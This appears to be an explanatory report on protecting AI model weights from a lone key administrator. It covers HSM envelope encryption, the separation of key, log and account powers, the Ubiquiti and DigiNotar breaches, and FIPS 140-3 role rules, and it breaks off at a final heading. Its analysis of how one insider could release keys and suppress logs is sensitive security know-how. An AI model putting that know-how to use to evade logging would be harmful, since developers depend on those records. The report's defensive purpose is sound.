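# Key administrators who control both the decryption keys for model weights and the audit log

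## How weight keys are administered, and what it takes to use one unseen

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned during training, and anyone with a readable copy of the files that store them can run the model. To keep the weights private, a developer can encrypt the files and keep the decryption key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally. It can also rent a key service from a cloud provider, which holds the key in its own HSMs and uses it on authorised request. Either way, the people who run the system, called key administrators, create keys, write the rules on who may use them and hand out accounts. Some of them can also change what the system logs. An administrator with that power, or a thief with that administrator's password, might decrypt the weights without leaving a record for colleagues to find.

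The research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who steals the weights pays only to run the model, and does so without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that many safeguards reside in the weights themselves, so the thief gets those safeguards too.

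The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cites press reports about Meta and Mistral, but a leak is not necessarily a theft. Evidence about lone administrators therefore has to come from cases involving other kinds of secrets.

Weights have one advantage for the defender, which is that they are a single digital object and so are well suited to encryption. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with a developer's research know-how, which is scattered across code, documents and people's heads and so can't all be encrypted.

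### Two keys and one request

Weight files run to terabytes, and pushing that much data through an HSM at every start-up would be impractical. So two keys share the work. A data key $d$ encrypts the weight files $W$ on an ordinary server. The weight key $k$, which stays in the HSM, encrypts only the data key:

$$C = \mathrm{Encrypt}(d, W), \qquad E = \mathrm{Encrypt}(k, d)$$

The developer stores $C$ and $E$ side by side and erases $d$. A thief who copies both can read neither without at least one use of $k$. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, calls this envelope encryption and recommends it partly because an operator can put the same files under a different weight key by re-encrypting a short data key, without re-encrypting terabytes of files. In AWS's key service, $k$ never leaves the HSMs unencrypted, so an administrator can't take an unencrypted copy from them and has to get an HSM to use it.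 If a customer imported the key, however, a copy may survive where it was made. The term "key release" covers any operation that lets a requester decrypt the weights, whether the device decrypts a data key or hands over a key.

When a server starts up to answer customers' questions, it reads $C$ and $E$ from storage and sends $E$ to the key service with a request to decrypt, as AWS's *Generate data keys* describes. The service checks the caller against the key policy, the rules attached to a key that set who may use it and who may change the rules. According to AWS, even the person who created a key has no permission on it without an explicit grant. If the developer also bound a label to the data key at encryption, such as a project name, AWS decrypts only if the request repeats the label exactly. If everything matches, the HSM decrypts $E$ internally and the service returns $d$. The server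 decrypts the weights, starts the model and erases $d$ from memory.

CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, records the request. The sample entry in AWS's *Decrypt* includes the caller's account, the time to the second, the network address the request came from, the key's identifier and the label. It omits the data key in both encrypted and decrypted form, so nobody can use the log to open the files. CloudTrail also logs failed requests, with an error code.

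The key service logs one entry per release and does not record what happens next. AWS does not track data keys after returning them. Anyone who keeps a copy of $d$ never has to request it again, and copying the decrypted files adds nothing to the key log. The entry also omits Alice's reasons. Google Cloud partly addresses this for its own key service by recommending that only a service account, an identity that belongs to a program, hold permission to encrypt and decrypt with keys that protect a customer's stored data. If a developer follows that advice, a person's name in the log is itself a warning sign. A reviewer can also compare the key log with storage records. In AWS's *Amazon EC2 example one*, both records carry the same volume identifier, so a reviewer can look for releases that match no storage event.

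### Three powers

Whether a lone administrator can exploit this arrangement depends on who holds three powers:

- the power to release the key;
- the power to change what the system logs, or where the log goes;
- the power to create or reset roles, which includes other people's accounts.

Suppose a developer divides three powers among three people. Ines can release the key, Marek runs the log, and Tova manages accounts. Ines can decrypt the weights at any time, but Marek's log will record it. Marek can stop the log, but he cannot use the key, so he has no decryption of his own to hide. Tova could create a new account for herself with the right to decrypt, but Marek's log would record both the new account and the decryption, provided that she has no control over Marek's own accounts.

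Merging two of the jobs can let one person use a key unseen. If Ines also runs the log, she can do this without anyone's help. If Marek also manages accounts, he can create a key user (a person or program allowed to decrypt with a key) and act as that user while the log is off. Merging Ines's job with Tova's leaves the log with Marek, but if managing accounts includes resetting his password, whoever holds the merged job can log in as him. Success would then depend on whether the reset leaves a trace somewhere else and whether Marek wonders why he can't log in. An account manager with no limits on her permissions doesn't need a merger, because she can make herself an account for each of the other jobs.

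The last case shows why a list of current permissions is a poor guide. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates the problem with a user called O'Hara. To learn whether O'Hara could ever read a file, a reviewer has to check whether he has access now, whether he may change the rule on access, whether he may change who may change it, and so on up. The paper's glossary defines two ways of arranging this. Under "self control", each authorisation specifies who may alter it, as a key policy does. "Hierarchical control" places the authorisations in a tree, where each is governed by the one above it and somebody holds the authority at the top.

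The same paper contains the principle behind nearly every remedy, which Saltzer and Schroeder called separation of privilege. Where feasible, a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. Once the mechanism is locked, different people or organisations can hold the two keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose what is inside. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with pointing out the principle's relevance to computers in 1973, and gave bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples.

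Later practice has split the idea into several rules. Separation of duties gives the parts of a dangerous action to different roles, as with Ines, Marek and Tova. Dual control requires two people for a single action, and a quorum extends this to any M of N named holders. Separating Ines from Marek means a release leaves a record, while dual control over the release means Ines can't perform it alone.

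US government guidance makes the same separation. Control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the national standards institute, calls for different staff to administer access control and audit; the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces the wording. Control AU-9(4) limits the management of logging to a chosen subset of privileged users because, according to CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*, privileged people who are themselves under audit may inhibit the auditing or modify the records. Organisations usually comply by creating an auditor role that configures and reads the log but has no power over keys. Open Security Architecture lists further enhancements to AU-9, including two-person authorisation for moving or deleting audit records, read-only access, and storage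 on a machine with a different operating system. NIST leaves blanks in several of these for the organisation to fill in, so two companies can claim the same control and mean rather different things by it.

Software can detect some risky combinations of permissions. Google Cloud's Security Command Center reports any account, including a project owner's, that has permission both to administer a key and to use it for cryptographic operations. As Google describes the check, it does not cover control of the audit log.

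### Stolen credentials, threats and willing insiders

Saltzer and Schroeder's list of accident, deception and breach of trust does not include threats. The law firm Hogan Lovells, summarizing the ways RAND says attackers might reach weights, groups extortion, bribes and insider threats under "human intelligence". These are worth separating for a key administrator, because what a person can supply depends on why that person is acting.

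| What the release may require | Compromised (a thief has the credentials) | Coerced (acting under threat) | Willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware token, a small device the user must plug in or touch | Only if the thief steals or borrows it too | Yes | Yes |
| Presence in the room with the HSM | No | Yes, while the threat holds | Yes |
| A colleague's approval | By impersonation | By a false reason given under pressure | By a false reason prepared in advance |

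An administrator whose account has been compromised is still honest and can help detect the misuse. If the system alerts administrators whenever their accounts are used, they may notice a decryption they didn't make. The alert doesn't help when an administrator willingly misuses the key, since they expect it, and it helps little when an administrator is coerced, since they may be too frightened to respond.

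Someone who coerces an administrator must keep control of them until the copying is over. If a second person must also approve, the coercer has to control both. This also protects the administrator, since there is less point in threatening someone who cannot comply alone. The requirement is harder to fake if both people must be physically present. The two-person rule in Aerospace Corporation's *AU-9(5)*, written for systems that command spacecraft, requires two authorised people to be present for all access and all actions. Remote approval by the second person is much weaker, because a stolen password may be enough to produce it.

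An administrator willing to misuse a key can take the time to learn who reads the log and on which days, and can ask for an approval that looks routine. A recent criminal case may show how patient an insider can be, if the allegations hold up. *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to the complaint, cameras placed him near the room on nearly a dozen occasions in a month, though he had no authority to enter it. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights. The charge concerns conversations, not keys, and no court has ruled on it.

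Real cases can also mix the types. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a malicious insider who uses compromised credentials to download weights from the model registry, where a company stores its finished models. Such a person can enter the building and also make the log record a colleague's name instead of their own.

### Four questions

Four questions settle whether a given HSM, key service or procedure would stop one administrator acting alone:

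1. Can one person release the key?
2. Can that person suppress the record?
3. Can that person create or reset a second identity to supply a missing approval?
4. Does the attempt leave a record beyond that person's reach that someone reads in time?

The theft succeeds unseen if the key comes out and the answer to the fourth question is no. The key comes out if the answer to the first question is yes, or if the rules require two approvals and the answer to the third is yes, since one person can then provide both. Suppressing the record usually makes the fourth answer no, but switching off a log may itself create an entry in another log that the administrator does not control. This makes going unseen a demanding standard for the thief. It is also demanding for the defender, because a theft recorded in a perfect log still counts as unseen if nobody opens the log until the quarterly review.

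### Reading the record in time

Saltzer and Schroeder discussed the suggestion that reliable recording might sometimes replace prevention. Their example was a tactical plan, which planners can replace if they know the enemy has read it, leaving the old version worthless. A copied model, however, keeps running, and the developer cannot recall it or disable it by changing the key. A record that someone reads a week later identifies the thief and may help a prosecutor, but it does not prevent the theft. Saltzer and Schroeder were also doubtful about recording in computers, because a clever attacker can undo records of tampering stored inside the system. For this reason, the fourth question is about a record beyond the administrator's reach.

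CloudTrail delivers its log files about five minutes after a request on average, with no guarantee, according to AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files*. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to cross a ten-gigabit-per-second link at full speed, so someone who reacts to the log entry at once has a few minutes to stop the transfer, or more if the model is larger or the link slower. If the encrypted files were already copied out, there is no time to react, because only the data key, which is a few dozen bytes long, remains to be taken. In that case, only a control that acts before the key is released, such as a second approver, can prevent the loss.

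Alarms on the encrypted files are worth having in addition to the key log. RAND notes that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends watching for unusually large downloads from the registry and for jumps in outbound traffic after privileged access.

Staff may not notice misuse of an administrator account within minutes. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes a Beijing engineer who, in September 2024, logged in to a server cluster that his department was no longer supposed to use. His old password still worked. He used top administrator rights to order the deletion of another department's files, then went home. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, by which time 89 terabytes had gone. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months. Copying files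 would probably be harder to notice than deleting files that a whole department needed for its work, because copying leaves the originals in place and everything running.

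## Ubiquiti and DigiNotar: two thefts in which the log was altered

In December 2020 an engineer at Ubiquiti, a New York maker of wireless equipment, copied gigabytes of his employer's data and changed how long the company kept its logs. In July 2011 an outsider took over administrator accounts at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and used keys held in an HSM to sign hundreds of false certificates. Records of many of those certificates disappeared from the servers. Neither theft involved model weights. Only the Ubiquiti thief was a genuine administrator, and the data he copied was not protected by an HSM.

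### An administrator on the investigating team

Nickolas Sharp joined Ubiquiti in August 2018 as a senior developer. He was also its AWS cloud administrator and had access to credentials for the company's servers at AWS and GitHub, a service that stores source code, according to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Pleads Guilty To Stealing Confidential Data* (2023) from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Prosecutors call his employer "Company-1". The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case* (2023) names Ubiquiti and adds that Sharp's duties included securing its cloud infrastructure.

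According to Slashdot's summary of the indictment, Sharp copied data from AWS on 10 December 2020 and hundreds of code repositories from GitHub on 21 and 22 December. He was interviewing for another job at the time. He already had the credentials through his work. To hide where he was connecting from, he used a virtual private network (VPN) subscription he had bought in July. A VPN routes traffic through another company's machines, so logs show that company's address.

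Sharp also tampered with records. The prosecutors' sentencing announcement, *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (2023), reports that he altered files, including log retention policies, which set how long a company keeps its logs. He also renamed session files so that coworkers would appear responsible. The announcement gives neither the old retention period nor the new one. Sharp pleaded guilty to intentionally damaging a protected computer, among other crimes, and this tampering is the only computer damage the announcement describes.

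Ubiquiti discovered the breach and told its customers on 11 January 2021, according to The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company* (2021). The company didn't know who was behind it and put Sharp on the response team. That month he posed as an outside hacker and demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, to return the data and reveal a supposed weakness in the company's systems. Ubiquiti refused, and he published some of the files.

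An internet outage at his home exposed him by cutting his VPN connection while he was copying code from GitHub. When service returned, a log recorded his home IP address as the copying continued, The Record reports. Investigators also traced the VPN subscription to his PayPal account. FBI agents searched his house in Portland, Oregon, on 24 March 2021, three months after the last of the copying. He told them someone else must have used his PayPal account. Days later, posing as a whistleblower, he told journalists that an unknown hacker had gained top-level access to the company's AWS accounts. Ubiquiti's shares fell about 20 per cent in two days, a loss of more than $4 billion in market value.

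Agents arrested Sharp on 1 December 2021, and he pleaded guilty to three charges on 2 February 2023. On 10 May 2023 a federal judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay $1,590,487 in restitution.

A record did survive the tampering, but it showed Sharp's home address instead of the VPN company's only because his VPN failed. *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2021) quotes an FBI official who attributed Sharp's downfall to "a simple technical glitch". Neither the prosecutors nor The Record says whose log contained the home address. If it was GitHub's own, the settings Sharp could change may not have affected it.

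Sharp was also on the response team, where he could probably learn what his colleagues had found. A cloud administrator is an obvious person to ask for help with a cloud breach, so a developer of AI models that suspects misuse of a weight key would do well to have people with no control over that key read the log first.

### DigiNotar's keys stayed active

When a browser opens a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. The browser accepts the certificate if a certificate authority (CA) it trusts has signed it with the CA's private key. Anyone who can use that private key, even without copying it, can therefore impersonate any website. A weight key can likewise be misused without being copied.

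DigiNotar ran many such authorities, some of them for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the final report on the breach by the security firm Fox-IT, which investigated it. Software on eight CA servers managed the authorities and connected over the network to an HSM, which stored the private keys in encrypted form. To activate a key, an authorised employee had to put a smartcard into the HSM and enter a PIN. The servers and the HSM were in a room secured by interlocking doors, a hand scanner and another PIN check.

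DigiNotar also had a form of dual control. Two people had to approve a customer's request before an employee processed it, and the CA software then had the HSM sign the certificate. But the HSM did not check for these approvals. Once a card had activated a key, the HSM signed whatever the server sent it.

On 17 June 2011 the intruder got in through public web servers running outdated software, and on 1 July reached the secure part of the network. According to Prins's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (2011), all the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, a group of machines under common administration, so one username and a weak password gave access to all of them. The intruder began trying to create certificates on 2 July and succeeded on 10 July. Hoogstraaten and colleagues eventually used log entries to identify 531 rogue certificates, 446 from one server and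 85 from another, with names such as Google, Skype and the CIA.

The smartcards might have stopped this if DigiNotar had removed them after each use, but the servers did routine work at all hours. An authority regularly publishes a signed list of cancelled certificates, which the software can sign only while the private key is active. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that six of the eight servers produced such lists automatically for 62 authorities, 27 of them on a test server. They concluded that the keys for some authorities were always active. Even keeping a key inactive most of the time offered limited protection, because an intruder already on the server could wait for an employee to activate it.

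DigiNotar could not say when that had happened because it had no record of when cards had activated keys. The card for CCV, an authority that served electronic payments in shops, was the one exception because it had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion. The intruder had also broken into the CCV server and installed a password-cracking tool there. CCV was still the only authority that Fox-IT could clear of having issued rogue certificates, but Fox-IT's evidence was DigiNotar's account of where the card had been.

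A company that serves an AI model to customers has a similar reason to keep a key available. If its servers must be able to restart without staff, a program on those servers needs standing permission to obtain the key that decrypts the model weights. Someone who takes over such a server can make the same request as the program, and obtaining the key once is enough to decrypt the weights.

### A clean log that proved nothing

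DigiNotar's CA software logged the certificates it signed, but it stored the log on the CA servers, where the intruder had full administrative rights. The HSM also kept a limited log. Its maker recommended copying that log to a separate server, but DigiNotar had not done so. The HSM held entries only briefly and lost them whenever staff switched it off. They had switched it off by the time Fox-IT arrived, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues recovered nothing useful from it.

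The records left on the CA servers were incomplete. On the server that issued most of the rogue certificates, logging stopped for about six and a half hours, starting in the early hours of 11 July. The logs also contained more rogue certificates than the certificate database did, so the investigators concluded that someone had deliberately deleted records from the database. They never found the certificates for 198 of the 531 log entries. They also found 236 serial numbers with no matching certificate or log entry. Software errors may explain some of those, but at least one belonged to a rogue certificate for Google.

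Fox-IT concluded that suspicious log entries could support only tentative findings about what the intruder had done, and that a lack of them could not show that nothing had happened. For example, Prins had reported in September 2011 that the log files on the server for government certificates passed their integrity check and that investigators had found none deleted. The final report still found no rogue certificates in that server's log, but it found that logging had stopped for about eight hours on the night of 2 July, presumably because the intruder had turned it off. By Fox-IT's timestamps, the gap began about 25 minutes after the first trace of the intruder using administrator rights on that server.

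An integrity check can show that nobody has changed the entries in a file, but it can't show what happened during hours when the software wrote no entries. The check on DigiNotar's logs was also weak because an employee ran it with the same CA software that the intruder had controlled.

The figure of 531 is therefore a minimum. Investigators identified the rogue certificates by their unusual names, so they could have missed a false certificate with an ordinary name. Because nobody could establish what else the keys had signed, Fox-IT concluded that every authority on the eight servers except CCV had to lose its trusted status. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September 2011, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

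DigiNotar had discovered the intrusion through an automated test that compared issued certificates with the company's back-office records of customers' orders. The test had been out of action, and when it started working again on 19 July it found certificates that no customer had ordered. Prins reports that 128 were found that day, another 129 the next day and 75 more by 27 July. Staff revoked them all, telling browsers to stop accepting them.

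They missed a rogue Google certificate, created on 10 July, that did not appear in the CA system's records. From 4 August someone used it on a large scale to intercept traffic between Google and its users. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. The interception came to light on 28 August, when an Iranian user asked on a Google forum about a warning in his browser.

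### The four questions

| Question | Ubiquiti | DigiNotar |
|---|---|---|
| Can one person release the key? | Yes, in effect. Sharp's credentials gave him the data, with no separate key to obtain. | Yes, if the key was active. An inactive key needed a card and a PIN. |
| Can that person suppress the record? | Partly. Sharp changed log retention and session names, but his home address stayed in a log. | Yes, on the CA servers. Records kept on other machines survived. |
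| Can that person create or reset a second identity to supply a missing approval? | Sharp needed no approval. He made colleagues appear responsible instead. | The HSM asked for no second approval. One password opened all eight servers. |
| Does the attempt leave a record beyond that person's reach that someone reads in time? | No. Investigators identified Sharp after he had the data. | For most of the certificates found, yes. For the Google certificate, no. |

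By this test, Sharp's theft succeeded undetected, even though he went to prison for it. The DigiNotar result is mixed because a certificate authority can revoke a bad certificate, so finding one after nine days was soon enough if nobody had yet used it against anyone. Nine days would have been far too late for stolen model weights, because a developer cannot revoke them.

The DigiNotar intrusion may also have been the work of more than one person. Fox-IT used the word "intruder" without taking a position on how many people were involved. The case does establish that one set of administrator rights was enough, however many people shared it.

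DigiNotar's back-office records also don't meet the standard in the fourth question, because they were on the office network, parts of which the intruder had already taken over. The comparison worked because the intruder had left those records alone or had not known about the test. Another thief might alter them. For the same reason, a developer that compares key releases with storage records should keep the two under different administrators.

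### What separate logs and a quorum would have changed

At Ubiquiti, a second copy of the log in an account that Sharp did not administer would have survived his change to the retention settings. It might also have exposed the attempt to blame his coworkers, since it would show the original session names if he renamed the files afterwards, though not if he used false names from the start. The copy could have prevented the loss of the data only if someone had been watching it during the download.

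DigiNotar offers a partial test of separate storage, because its firewall kept records on a management machine that does not appear on Fox-IT's list of compromised systems. The records held almost 113 million entries for June and July 2011. Hoogstraaten and colleagues used them to date the intruder's arrival in the secure network to 1:16 a.m. on 1 July. That was nine days before the first rogue certificate, but investigators found the evidence only after the damage was done.

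A protected copy of the CA log would have helped more, since it would have listed a Google certificate that DigiNotar should not have issued. But staff could not have revoked that certificate from the log alone, because revocation requires a serial number and the CA software did not log serial numbers. The remedy Fox-IT recommended on 1 September avoided this problem by treating every certificate missing from the back-office records as revoked. With a complete list of names in July, DigiNotar might have taken that step before the large-scale interception of Google traffic began.

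Fox-IT also raised the possibility that the intruder had bypassed the CA software and sent requests directly to the HSM, but did not investigate it further. The software's log would miss such requests wherever the company stored it. Only the HSM is certain to handle every use of a key, so its log is the most important one to copy somewhere the administrator can't reach.

A quorum for activating keys would have given DigiNotar only limited protection. If activation had required three card holders, as some HSMs allow, the key would still have stayed active after they presented their cards, available to the server and to anyone who controlled it. To stop the intruder, the HSM would have had to require approval for every signature. DigiNotar could then no longer have signed its lists automatically, and people would have had to approve every certificate, when one CA server alone held records of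 more than 46,000. Before relying on a quorum, a developer has to know whether it applies only when someone activates the key or each time the key is used.

At Ubiquiti, requiring two people to approve any change to log retention would have added little work, because such changes are rare. The rule would have failed if Sharp could create or take over a second administrator's account, and it is unclear from the prosecutors' announcements whether he could. Requiring approval for every download would have been more disruptive, because developers copy source code all day. It is easier to require approval for using weight keys if programs make the routine requests, because colleagues then have few requests to approve.

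Keeping the card away from the HSM protected CCV at DigiNotar. This control suits a key that a company seldom needs. A developer could protect an archived or unreleased model this way, bringing the card holders together on the few days when someone has to open the files. A model that answers customers around the clock needs its key too often for this control to be practical.

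## FIPS 140-3: what the standard requires of roles and what it leaves to the buyer

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs, including HSMs, that hold keys and use them to encrypt or decrypt. HSM makers advertise their FIPS certificates, which carry a level from 1 to 4. The certificate covers the device's design and how it recognises its operators. The buyer chooses those operators, and the standard does not prevent the buyer from giving every role to the same person, so even a high level does not guarantee protection against insiders.

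### What a laboratory tests

FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. A notice in the Federal Register (2019) specifies the edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012), and a companion standard on testing. Vendors hire independent, accredited laboratories to test their modules, as NIST's *FIPS PUB 140-3* describes. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then review the results. They have validated more than 5,000 modules since the programme began, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, and over 1,000 of those validations are active.

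US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they need cryptography to protect information. NIST treats data encrypted by any other module as plaintext. A private AI developer has no such duty unless a contract imposes one, but it can still use the certificate to compare products.

The requirements fall into eleven areas, including physical security and self-tests. Clause 7.4, on roles, services and authentication, deals with who may operate the module. Each area gets its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of them.

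A laboratory examines the module and the vendor's documents but does not check who holds the passwords at a customer's site. The introduction to the newest edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), states that conformity "is not sufficient to ensure that a module is secure" and that owners of sensitive information should assess their own risks. A separate document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Testing cryptographic modules in their operational environment*, covers checks at the customer's site. It has recommendations and checklists for installing, configuring and operating a module, but a FIPS certificate is not evidence that anyone has worked through them.

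### Roles and logins at the four levels

Clause 7.4.2 requires every module to support a crypto officer, the role that initialises and manages the module. *FIPS 140-3*, a guide by the consultancy Corsec, notes that this is the only mandatory role. The previous standard, FIPS 140-2, also required a user role for people and programs that only use keys, but under FIPS 140-3 a vendor may leave it out.

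Clause 3.30 of the 2025 edition defines the crypto officer and gives three examples of the role's work: initialising the module, managing its keys and other sensitive parameters, and auditing. The definition therefore puts the key administrator's job and the auditor's job in one role, which matters for anyone worried about a lone administrator. A vendor can separate them, since the same edition refers elsewhere to "any other administrative role", but it doesn't have to. The role's name can be confusing, because on Thales's Luna HSMs a "Crypto Officer" is a key user.

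Every module must also provide services that let an operator view its status and version, run self-tests, perform an approved cryptographic function and erase its keys. Decrypting a data key is a cryptographic function that uses a secret key, so the operator needs an authorised role. Clause 7.4.1 exempts only services that do not affect keys or other security parameters, such as showing status.

Clause 7.4.4 sets out how the module checks an operator, and this is where the four levels differ most.

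| Level | Check required | What the operator presents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None. The operator only selects a role. | Nothing |
| 2 | Role-based | A credential for the role, which several people may share |
| 3 | Identity-based | A credential for an individual account that has permission for the role |
| 4 | Multi-factor and identity-based | At least two kinds of credential for the same account, such as a password and a smartcard |

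Moving from level 2 to level 3 helps an investigator. If four administrators share the crypto officer's password on a level 2 module, a log can show that the crypto officer logged in but not which of the four it was. A level 3 module can distinguish their accounts, although it can't detect whether two accounts belong to the same person.

Level 4 makes stolen credentials harder to use but does not restrict an administrator who holds both the password and the card. The standard's other authentication rules are also aimed at outsiders. FIPS 140-2, for example, required that a random guess at a credential have less than a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding.

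If a module arrives with factory passwords, clause 7.4.4 requires someone to replace them at first use. In September 2025, NIST added an item on who replaces them to its official interpretations of the standard, according to the agency's change log, *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*. An employee who sets up every account may know every new password.

### Separate people, quorums, split keys and logs

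Clause 7.4.1 explicitly allows a single operator to assume several roles, so different roles need not be held by different people. If more than one operator is logged in at once, the module must keep their roles separate internally so that one session cannot use another's rights, but both sessions may belong to the same employee. A level 3 module must also check an operator's permission before allowing a switch of roles, but an administrator with permission for both roles passes the check. NIST has revised its interpretation of authorised roles twice, in November 2023 and March 2024, and does not describe either revision in its log as a rule about separate people.

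No clause requires a quorum for using a key, though two provisions could easily be mistaken for such a requirement. Level 4 requires multi-factor authentication, in which one operator presents two credentials. Clause 7.4.3 requires two independent internal actions before a module enters bypass, a mode in which it passes data through unencrypted. This guards against a single fault activating bypass by accident, but one operator can trigger both actions.

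The standard comes closest to dual control in clause 7.9.5, which deals with keys entering or leaving the module. At levels 3 and 4, a secret key that crosses the module's boundary in plaintext has to do so in parts, under a procedure called split knowledge. In the simplest version, the key $k$ is the bit-by-bit sum of two components:

$$k = k_1 \oplus k_2$$

One custodian enters component $k_1$ of the key $k$, another enters component $k_2$, and the module combines them. The module must separately authenticate the individual account used to enter each component. If $k_1$ is random, neither component alone reveals anything about $k$ except its length.

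The split-knowledge requirement protects keys that a company imports by hand or prints for a safe, but it has little bearing on the theft of model weights. A key that the HSM generates internally never has to be imported, and a key that enters or leaves encrypted doesn't have to be split. A server that requests a data key normally receives it over an encrypted connection, so the requirement doesn't add a second person to a routine key release. Even during manual entry, one employee with two accounts could type in both components.

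The standard contains an audit requirement, but it seldom applies to an HSM. Testing laboratory atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020) places the requirement at level 2 for modules with a modifiable operational environment, which usually means cryptographic software on an ordinary server where the operator can install other programs. Clause 7.6.3 requires the operating system to log events such as the use of a crypto officer's security functions. An HSM normally runs only its maker's firmware, so the clause does not apply to it. Thales's security policy (2021) for its Luna USB HSM, a level 3 module under FIPS 140-2, lists the operational environment as "N/A".

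A hardware module can earn a level 3 certificate without keeping an audit log. A log that loses its entries whenever staff switch the module off, as the one in DigiNotar's HSM did, would not disqualify a module either.

Many HSMs exceed these minimums. A buyer can check whether a particular one does by reading its security policy, a public document that the vendor must supply for validation and that sets out the rules the module enforces. For example, the Luna policy has a section on M of N authentication, and its list of abbreviations includes a key for security audit logging. The policy leaves out features that the host appliance enforces, and it assumes that "trained and trustworthy administrators" configure and maintain the equipment. That assumption is reasonable for a document about a device, but a defender needs to plan for an administrator who is not trustworthy.

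### NIST's rules for the organisation

NIST covers the assignment of people to duties in other publications, which apply to organisations and their systems. The main one is SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Under control AC-5, on separation of duties, the organisation identifies and documents which duties need separate people, then sets access permissions to match. A model developer could list key administration, log administration and account management as such duties, and an assessor could compare the list with the existing accounts.

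AC-3(2), dual authorisation, goes further by requiring the system to enforce approval from two people for actions the organisation chooses. NIST suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder. For weight keys, the obvious candidates for dual authorisation are changes to the key policy, changes to log settings and any release of a key to a person instead of a program.

For the log, the basic form of AU-9 requires the organisation to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert named staff when it detects any of these. An administrator with authorised access to the log could still erase the evidence without breaching that wording, so the enhancements matter more. They include limiting who manages logging, storing records on write-once media (AU-9(1)), keeping copies on a physically separate system (AU-9(2)) and using cryptography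 to reveal changes (AU-9(3)).

An organisation that claims to follow SP 800-53 may have adopted only some of this. NIST publishes three baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. AC-5 and the limit on who manages logging begin at the moderate baseline. Separate storage and cryptographic protection appear only in the high baseline. None of the three includes dual authorisation, either for privileged actions under AC-3(2) or for deleting audit records under AU-9(5). A federal system can therefore meet the high baseline without any two-person rule, though its owner may add one.

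NIST's SP 800-152 (2015), *A Profile for U.S. Federal Cryptographic Key Management Systems*, makes the audit administrator a separate role that manages and reviews the event log and has no part in operating the system. This is much closer to what a defender of model weights needs than the crypto officer of ISO/IEC 19790, who can both operate the system and manage the log. But NIST wrote the profile for federal systems, and an HSM's FIPS certificate is not evidence that the buyer follows it.

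### Old certificates and a new edition

NIST began accepting modules for validation under FIPS 140-3 in September 2020, while older FIPS 140-2 certificates remained active. Under its timetable, as updated in April 2026, agencies could choose a FIPS 140-2 module for a new system through 21 September 2026. NIST was then to move the remaining certificates to its Historical list, which lets agencies keep the modules in existing systems only. A buyer should check a module's current status in NIST's public entry for it, because a data sheet may still list the old certificate. FIPS 140-3 modules normally stay on the Active list for five years, or two if NIST granted an interim validation.

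A move to the Historical list does not change the device itself, and it has little effect on the insider problem, since FIPS 140-2, like FIPS 140-3, allowed one operator to assume several roles. A company that replaces a FIPS 140-2 module with a FIPS 140-3 one and gives the new logins to the same employee is as exposed to that employee as before.

Laboratories test modules for FIPS 140-3 certificates against the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, which ISO has withdrawn. ISO and IEC replaced it with a third edition in February 2025, and an identical American edition, the Information Technology Industry Council's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 19790:2025(2025)* (2025), followed in October. FIPS 140-3 names the 2012 edition, so neither publication changes it automatically, and NIST's standards page still refers to the 2012 edition.

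People in the field are already working out what the new edition would require. atsec's *Highlights from ICMC 2025*, a report from an industry conference, describes a session by Carolyn French on the edition's "gray areas". The new edition's foreword mentions new and reworded requirements in clause 7, which includes the rules on roles, so a buyer should not assume every clause will carry over unchanged. However, the 2025 definition of the crypto officer still includes auditing.

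### One person with every login

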